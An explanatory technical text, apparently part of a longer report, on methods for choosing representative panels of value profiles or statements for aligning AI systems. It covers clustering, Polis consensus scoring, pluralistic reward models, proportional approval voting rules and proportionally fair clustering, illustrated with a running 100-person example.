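Often the budget fixes k. When it doesn't, analysts commonly use one of two rules, both of which appear in *Voter Coalitions and democracy in Decentralized Finance* (2022), a study of voters in the cryptocurrency lending organisation MakerDAO. The *elbow method* plots the k-means total against k and chooses the k at which the curve flattens. In the 100-person example, the total is 15,536 with one centre, 2,080 with two, 80 with three and 0 with four. The last drop, which comes from separating the two largest groups, is practically invisible on a graph of these numbers.

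The *silhouette score* compares a person's average distance to the other members of their own cluster (a) with their average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster (b). The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), so it is close to 1 for someone much closer to their own cluster than to any other. Averaged over the 100 people, it is 0.89 with two clusters, 0.96 with three and 1 with four, so choosing the number of clusters with the highest average does find all four groups. Real populations rarely separate this cleanly. The score also requires at least two clusters, so it cannot show that a population is a single group.

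Choosing the number of clusters also takes judgement. *Opinion Change or Differential Turnout* tried two, three and four clusters on the Austin budget survey and kept three because these gave the clearest picture. It then resampled the responses and clustered them again, and on average 98.6% of responses from 2020 and 96.7% from 2021 kept the same label. This check helps guard against bad starts and small samples, but it can't detect when two large groups have been merged, because the people at 0 and 2 would land in the same cluster nearly every time.

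Reducing the number of dimensions before clustering limits which groups can appear. The MakerDAO study reduced its voting records to 115 dimensions, which preserved 95% of the variance. Polis keeps two, so it cannot separate groups that its map places at the same point, whatever the value of k.

### Opinion groups in Polis

Polis clusters people while they are still voting. According to Small and colleagues, the software drops participants who voted on fewer than seven statements, places the others on its two-dimensional map and runs k-means with 100 centres, mainly to reduce the data needed to redraw the map. It then clusters those 100 centres into two, three, four and five groups and compares the silhouette scores. Polis switches to a new number of groups only after that number has scored best four times in a row, which keeps the display from changing constantly. *Opinion Groups*, by the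 Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, describes k-means as very old, simple and limited in the patterns it can find, but predictable and easy to interpret.

Each update starts from the axes and centres of the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on how the conversation unfolded. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone in 112 conversations, keeping Polis's other settings. The result matched the reported number in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Gelauff doesn't argue that the recomputed numbers are better, and could not reproduce the reported groups from the data that Polis exports. Changing the random starting points left the grouping identical in 97.8% of cases, so they were not the cause. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own cluster analysis after voting closes.

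Polis uses the groups to decide which statements count as common ground. It estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, then multiplies these shares to get the statement's *group-aware consensus* score. If there are two groups and 85% of each agrees, the score is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The formula doesn't weight groups by size, so a small group's opposition lowers the score as much as a large group's.

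Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used this score to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, 275 of which passed moderation. Polis found two opinion groups. The published map lists 708 people in one and 386 in the other, 92 more in total than the reported 1,002 participants. The researchers kept the statements with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cutoff at 0.723, so a statement with 85% support in both groups would have just missed it.

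The product protects only the groups that k-means finds. If 100 of the 708 people in the larger group reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, the larger group's share is 608/708, or 0.86, the smaller group's is 1, and the statement comfortably passes. If those 100 people had formed their own cluster, the score would have been close to zero.

It is also unclear whether the two groups were real camps. Two is the smallest number Polis considers, and Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes. Training the chatbot on the constitution, which is a panel of statements, did not make its opinions more like the public's. On a benchmark of US survey questions, its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than those of a chatbot trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The researchers think this is because it declined to give opinions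 more often.

### Reward models for hidden groups

In 2024, several teams applied the same idea to reward functions. Their data were annotators' choices between pairs of AI responses, and they didn't need to know in advance who belonged to which group. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a procedure that is k-means in all but name, with reward functions as the centres. Under a reward function r, the standard model of choice says that an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability

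e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The procedure assigns each annotator to the reward function that makes their choices most probable, retrains each function on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps.

The team then trains a single chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off, regardless of its size. If the three clusters on the line were at 1, 20 and 40, and reward fell steadily with distance, the chatbot would end up at 20.5, halfway between the outer clusters. Eighty of the 100 people would be at least 18 points away.

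To test the method, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices correctly but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. In a separate test with two reward models, the procedure sorted every simulated annotator into the right group within four rounds. But the groups in that test were the same size, so it doesn't show that the procedure would find a minority of one in eleven, the case where a single reward model did worst.

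Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assign annotators to clusters in much the same way but train a separate chatbot for each cluster. They prove a bound on how far the chatbots fall short of what their users want. The bound includes a trade-off between how closely the members of each cluster agree, which improves with more clusters, and how reliably the reward models can be estimated from the same data, which gets worse. A developer who has only a few choices from each annotator should therefore use fewer clusters, even if the population is very diverse.

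Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, drop the requirement that each person belong to one group. Their model gives every person an ideal point and predicts that they will prefer the response closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted mix of K shared prototypes:

aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢₖpₖ,

where person i's weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The model learns the prototypes, the weights and the space in which it measures distance, all from the annotators' choices. To place a newcomer, it keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates only the newcomer's weights from some of their answers.

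This is an efficient description of a population, but the prototypes don't make a good panel. On the line, two prototypes at 0 and 40 describe all 100 people exactly. Someone at 2 is 95% the first and 5% the second, and someone at 20 is half of each. A developer who used the two prototypes as profiles would have no profile to represent the people at 20.

Later work has been more critical of sorting annotators into fixed groups. *MPO* (2025) argues that the MaxMin approach makes training unstable, because it balances competing goals, and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute. Halpern and colleagues object that clustering assumes a group's preferences stay the same across contexts, when people's preferences shift with context, and that very small groups supply too little data to train on. Sorting annotators by their choices also requires a record of who made which choice.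 *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) addresses the case where developers don't have one.

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. These models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, against 52.1% for a single model trained on everyone. All three did little better than guessing, which would score 50%, and differences of about a point between them are weak evidence that clustering helps. The data may partly explain these results. Chen, Rege and colleagues argue that existing preference datasets hide disagreement because annotators had to follow rigid instructions.

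Clustering is still the typical way to train several reward models, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Some newer methods, such as PAL, instead give each person their own mix of shared components. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds a reward model for every annotator from such mixes and treats every model as a potential jury member. The shared components only make the models easier to learn, and choosing the jury is a separate step.

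## Electing a panel with proportional voting rules

Clustering gave the 80 people at 0 and 2 a single shared profile. Proportional voting rules instead base representation on the number of people in each group. In a *committee election*, voters choose k winners from a list of candidates. A developer can choose a panel this way by treating value profiles as the candidates and the population as the voters. Each person casts an *approval ballot*, which lists the candidates they accept.

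The same rules work whether the candidates are statements, reward functions or profiles of whole people, but the experiments described below all used statements. People can easily read a statement and say whether they agree, but few would want to read a stranger's answers to 57 questions and decide whether that stranger could stand in for them. To elect a panel of profiles, a developer would usually have to compute the ballots, for example by assuming that everyone accepts any profile within some distance of their own. Any error in the distance measure then carries over into the ballots.

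Suppose each of the 100 people on the line approves any profile within 2 points of their own position, and there is one candidate at each of 0, 2, 20 and 40. The 80 people at 0 and 2 all approve the candidates at both of those positions. The ten people at 20 and the ten at 40 approve only the candidate at their own position. The panel has three places, so the quota is still about 33.3.

### How much a group can claim

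The obvious rule, which picks the k candidates with the most approvals, can leave a large minority unrepresented. Polis uses this rule for one of the lists it displays, and *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the problem. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% agree with another, every statement on the list comes from the first set.

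*Justified representation* (JR) rules this out. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) define a panel as satisfying JR if, in every group of at least n/k people who all approve some candidate in common, at least one person approves someone on the panel. They prove that such a panel always exists and that a simple procedure finds one. The procedure picks the candidate with the most approvals, sets aside everyone who approves it, and repeats with the people who remain.

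To see why this works, suppose one candidate would satisfy everyone in a quota-sized group, but the panel satisfies none of them. That candidate was available in every round and would have satisfied at least n/k new people. The procedure always picks the candidate that satisfies the most new people, so each of its k rounds must have satisfied at least n/k. The panel would then satisfy all n people, including the group, which contradicts the assumption.

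JR only requires that one member of the group approve something on the panel. Aziz and colleagues also considered stronger versions that require every member to do so, but some ballots make these impossible to satisfy. Suppose nine people are choosing three profiles, so the quota is three. Persons 1, 2 and 3 approve profile a; 3, 4 and 5 approve b; 5, 6 and 7 approve c; and 7, 8 and 9 approve d. Each profile has a full quota of supporters, at least one of whom approves no other profile, so giving every supporter an approved profile would take four places, and the panel has only three.

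A more serious weakness is that JR entitles a large group to no more than a small one. In the 100-person example, the panel at 0, 20 and 40 satisfies JR even though it gives 80% of the population one place out of three. It does so because any group of 34 or more people with a candidate in common must come from the 80, all of whom approve the profile at 0.

*Proportional justified representation* (PJR) entitles larger groups with enough candidates in common to more places. *Proportional Representation in Approval-based Committee Voting and Beyond* (2018) defines it for every whole number ℓ up to k. If a group of at least ℓ × n/k people has at least ℓ approved candidates in common, the panel must include at least ℓ candidates that somebody in the group approves. The 80 people are more than two quotas (66.7) and have two approved candidates in common, so PJR entitles them to two places. The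 panel at 0, 20 and 40 fails because it gives them only one, while the panel at 0, 2 and 20 passes.

PJR counts the places a group gets as a whole, whether or not any single member approves more than one of the profiles chosen. Suppose 100 people are choosing four profiles, so the quota is 25. Fifty of them all approve profiles A and B. Half of these fifty also approve C, and the other half also approve D. A panel with C and D but neither A nor B gives the fifty the two places that PJR requires. However, each of them approves only one panel member, when choosing A and B would have given every one of them two.

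*Extended justified representation* (EJR) closes this gap by requiring that at least one member of the group approve ℓ panel members. Any panel that satisfies EJR also satisfies PJR and JR. *A Polynomial-time Algorithm to Achieve Extended Justified Representation* (2017) gives a method for finding such a panel without checking every combination of candidates. Aziz and colleagues showed that testing whether an existing panel satisfies EJR is computationally hard.

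EJR assumes people are better off the more panel members they approve. Fish and colleagues think this assumption is wrong when each statement expresses a whole viewpoint. In their example, two people choose two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate each of two vaguer statements 2. EJR, extended to ratings, rules out the specific pair because the vague pair gives each person a total of 4 instead of 3. Fish and colleagues prefer the specific pair because it describes each person as well as possible.

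Their alternative, *balanced justified representation* (BJR), limits how many people one statement can represent. A panel satisfies BJR if everyone can be assigned to a panel member, with n/k people (rounded up or down) per member, so that no quota-sized group has a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if, for some statement and some rating level, every member rates that statement at or above the level and their assigned statement below it. The panel at 0, 20 and 40 also fails BJR. The profile at 0 can take at most 34 of the 80 people, so at least 46, more than a quota, are assigned profiles they reject. BJR implies JR, but neither BJR nor PJR implies the other.

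### Three rules applied to the 100 people

The *Chamberlin–Courant rule* (1983) maximises the number of people who approve at least one panel member. This is coverage with a yes-or-no test in place of a distance. The panels at 0, 20 and 40 and at 2, 20 and 40 each cover all 100 people. A panel with both 0 and 2 has only one place left for the other two groups, so it covers 90. The rule therefore picks 20, 40 and either 0 or 2, much as the clustering methods did.

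*Proportional Approval Voting* (PAV), which the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, also gives credit for further approved profiles, but less each time. A person who approves j panel members adds

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/j

to the panel's score. The panel at 0, 20 and 40 scores 100, because everyone approves exactly one member. With the panel at 0, 2 and 20, each of the 80 people adds 1.5 and each of the ten at 20 adds 1, for a total of 130. PAV therefore picks 0, 2 and one of the two far positions, which tie. Because a second profile counts for half, a group's second place is worth as much as the first place of a group half its size. Here, the second place for the 80 people is worth 40 points, and a first place for ten people is worth 10.

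| Panel | People who approve a member | PAV score | JR | PJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | 100 | 100 | satisfied | violated |
| 0, 2, 20 | 90 | 130 | satisfied | satisfied |

Aziz and colleagues proved that PAV always satisfies EJR and that replacing its weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on with any others breaks this guarantee. But finding the highest-scoring panel becomes impractical when the list of candidates is long. Thiele also proposed a faster version that fills one place at a time, which Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s, but it can violate even JR.

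*Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) describes the *Method of Equal Shares* under its earlier name, Rule X. Each of the 100 people gets one token, and each profile's price is the quota, 33.3 tokens. Supporters of a profile split its price, and the method always buys the profile that costs each supporter least.

1. The 80 supporters of the profile at 0 buy it for about 0.42 tokens each.
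2. The same 80 people buy the profile at 2 for another 0.42 each, which leaves them with about 0.17 each, or 13.3 tokens in total.
3. The ten people at 20 have ten tokens between them and so do the ten at 40, so neither group can afford its profile. The purchases stop with one place empty.

The unspent tokens add up to 33.3, the price of one profile, but they belong to three groups with no candidate in common. A usual remedy is to raise everyone's budget until the panel is full. Here each person would need 3.33 tokens before the people at 20 or 40 could buy anything, and those two groups would then tie for the last place on the panel.

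Phragmén's rule, which is older, also has voters buy candidates, but it gives them money gradually and buys each candidate as soon as its supporters can afford it. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) explains that giving voters all their money up front, as Equal Shares does, allows more purchases that give supporters good value for their money, which leads to stronger guarantees. Unlike Phragmén's rule, Equal Shares satisfies EJR.

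PAV and Equal Shares can still choose different panels, because PAV compares how many panel members people approve and Equal Shares compares how much influence they have had. Suppose six people are choosing a panel of twelve profiles. Three of them agree on three profiles, and each of these three also approves one that nobody else does. The other three people each approve three profiles that nobody else does. PAV picks the three shared profiles and the nine approved by the other three people, so everyone approves three members. Equal Shares gives each person enough money to buy two places. The three who agree split the cost of their shared profiles, which leaves each of them enough to buy the one that only they approve. They end up approving four members each, while the others approve two each.

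Both panels satisfy EJR, so EJR can't be used to choose between them. Peters and Skowron introduced Equal Shares in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism* (2019), where they formalise a notion of proportionality that it satisfies. They prove that no rule can satisfy this notion if, like PAV, it depends only on how many approved candidates each voter gets. Their notion seems the better one for a panel whose members count equally. The three people who agree are half of the population, but PAV gives them only three of the twelve places, so they lose influence over the AI system just because they agree.

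The results for the 100 people also depend on details that a developer might not think of as political, such as the list of candidates. If every person is a candidate, 80 of the 100 candidates are at 0 or 2. A PAV panel with three of them scores 80 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 147, while a panel with two of them and one person from a small group scores 130, so the people at 20 and 40 get no place. Equal Shares with rising budgets gives the same result, because the 80 people have enough tokens for a third profile once everyone has 1.25. Removing near-duplicates from the candidate list before the election would give one of the small groups a place. Chamberlin–Courant covers everyone with either list.

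The approval threshold matters just as much. If people accepted only profiles within 1 point of their own position, the people at 0 and 2 would reject each other's profiles. The panel at 0, 2 and 20 would then cover 90 people, and the panel at 0, 20 and 40 would cover only 60, so Chamberlin–Courant would choose the same kind of panel as PAV. JR by itself would require profiles at both 0 and 2. A later section covers rules that use distances directly and need no threshold.

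### Proportionality or diversity

With the 2-point threshold, Chamberlin–Courant and PAV serve different aims. Grossi notes that researchers studying online deliberation have formalised "representative" in two main ways, as proportionality and as diversity, and that PAV's score measures proportionality while coverage measures diversity. In the example, the choice between the two rules depends on whether a second acceptable profile for 80 people matters more than a first for ten people who have none.

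In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) argue for diversity when summarising a discussion. If a summary covers more people, more of them see that their input counted, which may increase their trust and willingness to take part again. It also gives a broader picture of what the group thinks. The selected statements usually become the basis for further discussion, so variety may also improve the group's reasoning.

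In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give an example of a summary that satisfies justified representation (JR) but that they call highly misleading. Nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. The summary states each opinion once, at equal length, so it covers everybody, but a reader would think the group was evenly split.

Weights can remove most of this conflict. If the profiles at 0, 20 and 40 have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, everyone has a profile they accept and no group has more influence than its share of the population. The 80 people lose only the distinction between 0 and 2, which by assumption doesn't matter to them. Coverage is therefore a reasonable aim for a developer who can attach reliable weights, or whose system answers each user from the best-fitting profile. A developer who plans to count every panel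 member equally needs a proportional rule. Even with weights, there is an argument for giving the 80% a second profile, as a fallback if the first turns out to describe them badly.

Coverage doesn't protect every small group, either. With three places and ten separate groups of ten, any rule leaves 70 people without a profile. Finding the panel with the best coverage is also computationally hard in general. Lindeboom and colleagues cite the standard result that repeatedly picking the candidate that covers the most new people achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. No fast method can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP.

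### Where the candidates come from

All of these guarantees depend on the list of candidates. If 40 people share a view but no statement on the list expresses it, they have no approved candidate in common, so JR's guarantee does not cover them. Fish and colleagues address this by treating every possible statement as a candidate and using a language model to search among them. Their process uses two kinds of query. A *discriminative query* predicts how a given person would rate a given statement. A *generative query* takes a group of people and a number r and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

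With 100 people and five places, the process first finds the statement whose 20th-highest rating is greatest. It adds this statement to the panel, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest and sets them aside. It then repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the panel satisfies BJR against all possible statements, including ones nobody has thought of. Suppose 20 people would all rate some other statement at 5 or higher. When the process first assigned a statement to any of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have picked a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least 5. The one it picked must also have had a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. Whoever it assigned from the group in that round was among that statement's 20 highest raters, so they rate their own statement at 5 or higher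 and have no complaint.

The model has to read a description of everyone in the group, which becomes impossible with a large population. Fish and colleagues proved that reading people in small batches can fail. Suppose again that there are 100 people and five places, but the model can read only 16 people at a time. For any 16 people, there might be a niche statement that they love and nobody else likes. If the model returns such a statement every time, at least 20 people will like none of the five, even if all 100 would have approved some other statement.

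This worst case requires an endless supply of niche statements, which probably doesn't exist for real opinions. Fish and colleagues measure the complexity of opinions by the size of the largest group in which every possible subset has a statement that appeals to its members and no one else in the group. If this number is finite, the process can use random samples of people and still satisfy BJR with high probability. The required sample size grows with the fourth power of k but does not depend on population size.

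In the abortion study, GPT-4o answered both kinds of query. Fish and colleagues tested its predictions against withheld ratings. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the 0-to-6 scale, and they put two different ratings in the right order 86.7% of the time. The model was worse at finding groups of people who might agree on a statement, so the researchers used clustering and nearest-neighbour searches for that step. They then had the model write a statement for each group and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. Clustering therefore helps to produce the candidates, but it doesn't decide how many places each camp gets.

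Three of the five final statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. The 100 people in the second sample gave their assigned statements an average rating of 5.31, compared with 2.74 for all the statements they saw. Part of that gap comes from the matching, because the researchers chose the assignment with the highest average rating.

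As a simpler alternative, the researchers also gave GPT-4o all 100 participants' answers in a single prompt and asked for five representative statements. These scored 5.15, which is 0.16 points lower than the statements chosen by the voting procedure. 78 people rated their statement "excellently" or "exceptionally", compared with 84 under the voting procedure. Most of the high satisfaction therefore doesn't depend on the voting procedure.

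The procedure did somewhat better on proportionality. For each set of five statements, the researchers looked for the largest group that would have had a complaint under BJR if a statement from the other set had been available. That group had five people for the elected panel and nine for the single-prompt panel, both well below the quota of 20. However, the test considered only five alternatives for each panel, while BJR covers every possible statement.

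Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia extended the method by replacing the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. Each statement counts toward the limit by its length, and a group can claim words in proportion to its size. They also allowed for errors in the answers to queries. Suppose predicted ratings are off by at most β points, and each generated statement has at least γ times the support of the best possible statement. If there are no other errors, a group can have a complaint only if it is at least 1/γ times the usual size and every member would gain more than 2β points. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, the group must be at least 25% larger than usual, and every member must gain more than 2 points. They also proved that no procedure can improve on the 2β.

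This guarantee depends on the largest prediction error, not the average one. On a scale from 0 to 6, a single prediction that is off by 3 points raises the allowance to 6 points, the full scale, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The experiments are therefore more useful than the theorem for judging the method in practice.

Their implementation, PROSE, summarised each of three sets of 80 patients' drug reviews in 160 words, which gave each patient control over two words. It also summarised the comments of 41 participants in the Polis conversation from Bowling Green in 164 words. For comparison, the researchers clustered people by text embedding and had GPT-4o write a statement for each cluster, with a word limit proportional to the cluster's size. Across the four datasets, PROSE's average ratings ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.79 to 3.28 for the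 clustering method.

All of these ratings are GPT-4o's predictions, made with a more elaborate prompt than the one PROSE used to choose its statements. The two prompts' predictions correlated only weakly, which makes the test more independent but also means that at least one of the prompts predicts people's ratings poorly. By the same predicted ratings, 5% to 19% of a sample of alternative statements would have given some group a valid complaint against PROSE's summaries, compared with 17% to 37% for clustering.

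### Ballots with most of the votes missing

The voting rules above assume that everyone has judged every candidate. In the Polis conversation about ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 statements, and the average participant voted on about 5% of them. A random sample of voters is still enough to estimate how many people approve of each statement. But a proportional rule also depends on which statements have the *same* supporters, and this is harder to estimate because few people vote on any particular combination.

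Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a panel of two. Half of the participants approve only statement 1, and the other half approve both 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% support, but JR requires the panel to include statement 1, since its supporters approve nothing else. An organiser who never shows any two of the three statements to the same person cannot tell them apart. Choosing two at random would leave out statement 1 a third of the time.

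Larger panels can require many more participants. Halpern and colleagues proved that if an organiser fixes in advance which statements each participant will see, then for some panel sizes the number of participants needed to guarantee JR grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that minimum rate, doubling the number of statements multiplies the required number of participants by 2,048.

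The algorithm therefore uses earlier votes to choose which statements later participants see. It starts with an arbitrary panel and shows each new participant the whole panel plus a few other statements. From the answers, it estimates how much each outside statement would add to the PAV score. It adds the statement with the largest estimated gain, removes the panel member whose loss lowers the score least, and repeats. It stops when no outside statement would add as much as 1/k to the average score per person.

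When the algorithm stops, the panel satisfies EJR. Suppose it did not. Then some group of at least ℓ × n/k people would have ℓ approved candidates in common, but each member would approve fewer than ℓ panel members. At least one of their common candidates must be missing from the panel. Adding it would raise each member's score by at least 1/ℓ. Since the group makes up at least ℓ/k of the population, the average score would rise by at least 1/k, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

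The same test works on any panel, however the developer chose it. In the 100-person example, 1/k is 0.33. Adding the profile at 2 to the panel at 0, 20 and 40 would give 80 people another half point each and raise the average by 0.4, so that panel fails. Adding the profile at 40 to the panel at 0, 2 and 20 would raise the average by only 0.1, so that panel passes. Every panel that passes satisfies EJR, but some panels that satisfy EJR fail the test.

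With real participants, each answer is a sample of what the population thinks, so the algorithm needs many answers before each swap. The worst-case bound on the number of participants needed for full EJR grows with the sixth power of the panel size, k. For the 197 statements from Taiwan, a panel of five, 20 votes per participant and a 5% risk of failure, Halpern and colleagues' formula gives a bound of about 4.3 billion participants. The bound falls to about 13 million for a weaker guarantee, under which a group must be twice as large to claim the same representation.

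Real conversations are much easier than the worst case. Halpern and colleagues simulated a more efficient version of the algorithm, which reuses old votes and shows promising statements more often, on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters each. With each voter voting on 20 statements, the panels passed the 1/k test in 83% of the runs and came reasonably close in the rest. The researchers filled in missing votes with a prediction model, so the population's views were partly estimated.

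A developer could instead predict the missing votes and then run an ordinary voting rule on the completed ballots. Halpern and colleagues think this is unlikely to give comparable worst-case guarantees. Grossi also objects on democratic grounds that predicting votes attributes attitudes to participants who never expressed them.

Coverage needs far fewer votes than proportionality. Lindeboom and colleagues use a similar adaptive method to fill the panel one place at a time. With high probability, the method comes as close as desired to the 63% guarantee, and the number of votes it needs grows only slightly faster than k times the number of statements. If participants answer about every statement but make occasional mistakes, the number of votes required grows roughly with the number of people times the number of statements, which is about as much work as asking everyone about everything. In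 tests on Polis and synthetic data, the algorithms did considerably better than these bounds suggest.

All the adaptive methods need to control which statements people see, so an organiser has to build them into the platform before voting starts. They also can't guarantee anything for a statement that arrives too late for enough people to vote on it. Halpern and colleagues suggest setting a deadline for submissions, as Polis has sometimes done.

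## Clustering with guarantees for large groups

Approval ballots need a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the result. Clustering avoids this problem, but it made 80 people share one profile. Since 2019, researchers have developed methods that work directly with distances and still give every quota-sized group a claim to a nearby profile. The theorems behind these methods hold for any kind of profile, whether a statement, a reward function or a whole person, but their usefulness depends on how good the distances are.

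### Blocking coalitions

Chen and colleagues, who posed the problem of the three parks, start from the idea that a quota of people could leave and form a cluster of their own. As before, let d(i) be the distance from person i to the nearest panel member, and let d(i, y) be the distance from person i to an unchosen centre y. A *blocking coalition* is a group of at least n/k people who would all be better off with the same y:

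d(i, y) < d(i) for every member i.

A panel is *proportionally fair* if it has no blocking coalition.

The 40 people at 0 block the k-means panel at 1, 20 and 40, because they are more than a quota (33.3) and a profile at 0 would suit them all better than their nearest profile, which is 1 point away. The 40 people at 2 block it for the same reason, since a profile at 2 would suit them better. The k-medoids panel at 0, 20 and 40 satisfies the people at 0, but those at 2 still block it. The people at 20 and 40 can't block any panel, because they total only 20, which is less than a quota.

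The definition doesn't use demographic labels, since any large enough group counts, whatever its members have in common. It also compares each person's distances only with that person's other distances, so it still makes sense if a distance of 0.3 means more disagreement for one person than for another, as it may with text embeddings.

Some populations have no proportionally fair panel, so Chen and colleagues also define an approximate version. A panel is *ρ-proportional* if no quota-sized group can find a centre that is more than ρ times closer to each person in the group than that person's nearest panel member is. Setting ρ = 1 gives exact proportional fairness.

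Ratios can make a small problem look large. The k-means panel is not ρ-proportional for any ρ, because moving the profile at position 1 to position 0 would reduce 40 people's distance from 1 to zero. But if one point on the scale makes no practical difference to how an assistant answers medical questions, those people have little reason to object. A developer who finds a large ρ should look at the distances themselves before changing the panel.

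### Greedy Capture

Chen and colleagues' method for finding an approximately fair panel, *Greedy Capture*, draws a circle around every candidate profile and lets all the circles grow at the same rate. When a circle contains a full quota of people whom no other circle has captured, its candidate joins the panel and captures them. The circles of chosen candidates keep growing and capture anyone else they reach. On the line, this happens:

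1. At radius 0, the circle around position 0 already contains 40 people and the circle around 2 contains another 40. Both candidates join the panel.
2. Only 20 people remain, so no other circle can ever contain a quota of uncaptured people.
3. At radius 18, the circle around 2 reaches the people at 20. At radius 38, it reaches the people at 40, and the procedure stops.

Greedy Capture has chosen two profiles and left the third place free. The developer can put any profile there, because 80 people already have one at their exact position and the other 20 are too few to block. A profile at 30 would minimise the largest distance, and one at 40 would minimise the total distance.

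Greedy Capture never chooses more than k profiles, since each one uses up a quota of people. Chen and colleagues prove that its panels are always (1 + √2)-proportional, or about 2.41-proportional. However, the panels are not always proportionally fair, even when a fair panel exists.

To see why, suppose a quota-sized group wants to move to an unchosen centre y. Let r be the distance from y to the group's farthest member, F. At radius r, the circle around y contained the whole group, yet y did not join the panel. Some member E must therefore already have been within r of a panel member x, which captured E. Two limits follow:

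- E's distance to x is at most r, so moving to y brings E closer by a factor of at most r/d(E, y).
- F is at most r + d(E, y) + r from x, going by way of y and E. Moving to y, at distance r, brings F closer by a factor of at most 2 + d(E, y)/r.

If we write z for r/d(E, y), then E gains at most a factor of z, and F gains at most a factor of 2 + 1/z. When z is at most 1 + √2, E gains at most a factor of 1 + √2. When z is larger, 1/z is below √2 − 1, so F gains less than a factor of 1 + √2. Either way, at least one member of the group gains no more than a factor of 1 + √2.

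The detour through y and E relies on the *triangle inequality*, the rule that going through a third point is never shorter than going straight. Euclidean distance obeys this rule, but 1 minus cosine similarity does not. For embeddings of length 1, Greedy Capture chooses the same panel with either measure. But 1 minus cosine similarity is then proportional to the square of Euclidean distance, so the guarantee weakens from a factor of 2.41 to about 5.83 when stated in terms of cosine similarity.

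### The best possible factor

No method can guarantee a factor below 2 for every population. Chen and colleagues show this with six people who are to get three profiles, so the quota is 2. The people form two groups of three, so far apart that no profile can serve both, which means one group gets at most one profile. Within each group, the distances to the three nearby candidates are:

| Person | Candidate P | Candidate Q | Candidate R |
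|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If the group gets P, A and B could both halve their distances by moving to R. A and C could do the same by moving from R to Q, and B and C by moving from Q to P. This is the paradox of majority voting, in which the majority's preferences form a cycle, so each option loses to another.

The gap between 2 and 2.41 stood for seven years, until Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026) raised the lower bound to 2.1508 in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*. They proved that it is enough to study a simpler problem, in which a single centre must withstand every strict majority, because many copies of a bad case placed far apart make a bad case for a whole panel. They then searched for bad cases by computer. They also found an example with only six candidates, checkable by hand, that rules out any factor below 2.1019.

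These are worst cases, and better guarantees are possible in some spaces. As Cookson and colleagues recount, Evi Micha and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that Greedy Capture achieves a factor of 2 in Euclidean space, and that an exactly fair panel always exists when distances are measured along the branches of a tree. A line is the simplest such tree, so voting cycles like the one above cannot arise when people differ on a single scale. Cookson and colleagues also show that, in general, the lower bound of 2 still holds when every profile must be a real member of the population.

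### Groups that fill several quotas

A blocking coalition needs a centre that is closer to each member than that member's nearest profile. A group that already has one good profile therefore has no further claim, however large it is. Aziz, Lee and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Proportionally Representative Clustering* with 10,000 people at one position, 1,000 at another and a panel of eleven. The quota is 1,000 people per profile, so one would expect ten profiles at the first position and one at the second. But the reverse split is also proportionally fair, because everyone still has a profile at distance zero.

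This panel works well if the system answers each user from the nearest profile, but if all profiles count equally, 9% of the population gets ten of the eleven votes.

*Proportionally Representative Fairness* (PRF) fixes this. It applies to every whole number ℓ up to k and every distance r. If a group fills ℓ quotas, and at least ℓ candidates are within r of all its members, then at least ℓ panel members must each be within r of at least one group member. In the example, with r = 0 and ℓ = 10, PRF requires ten profiles at the large group's position, provided the candidate list has that many there. PRF can guarantee closer profiles to tighter groups, since r is smaller for them.

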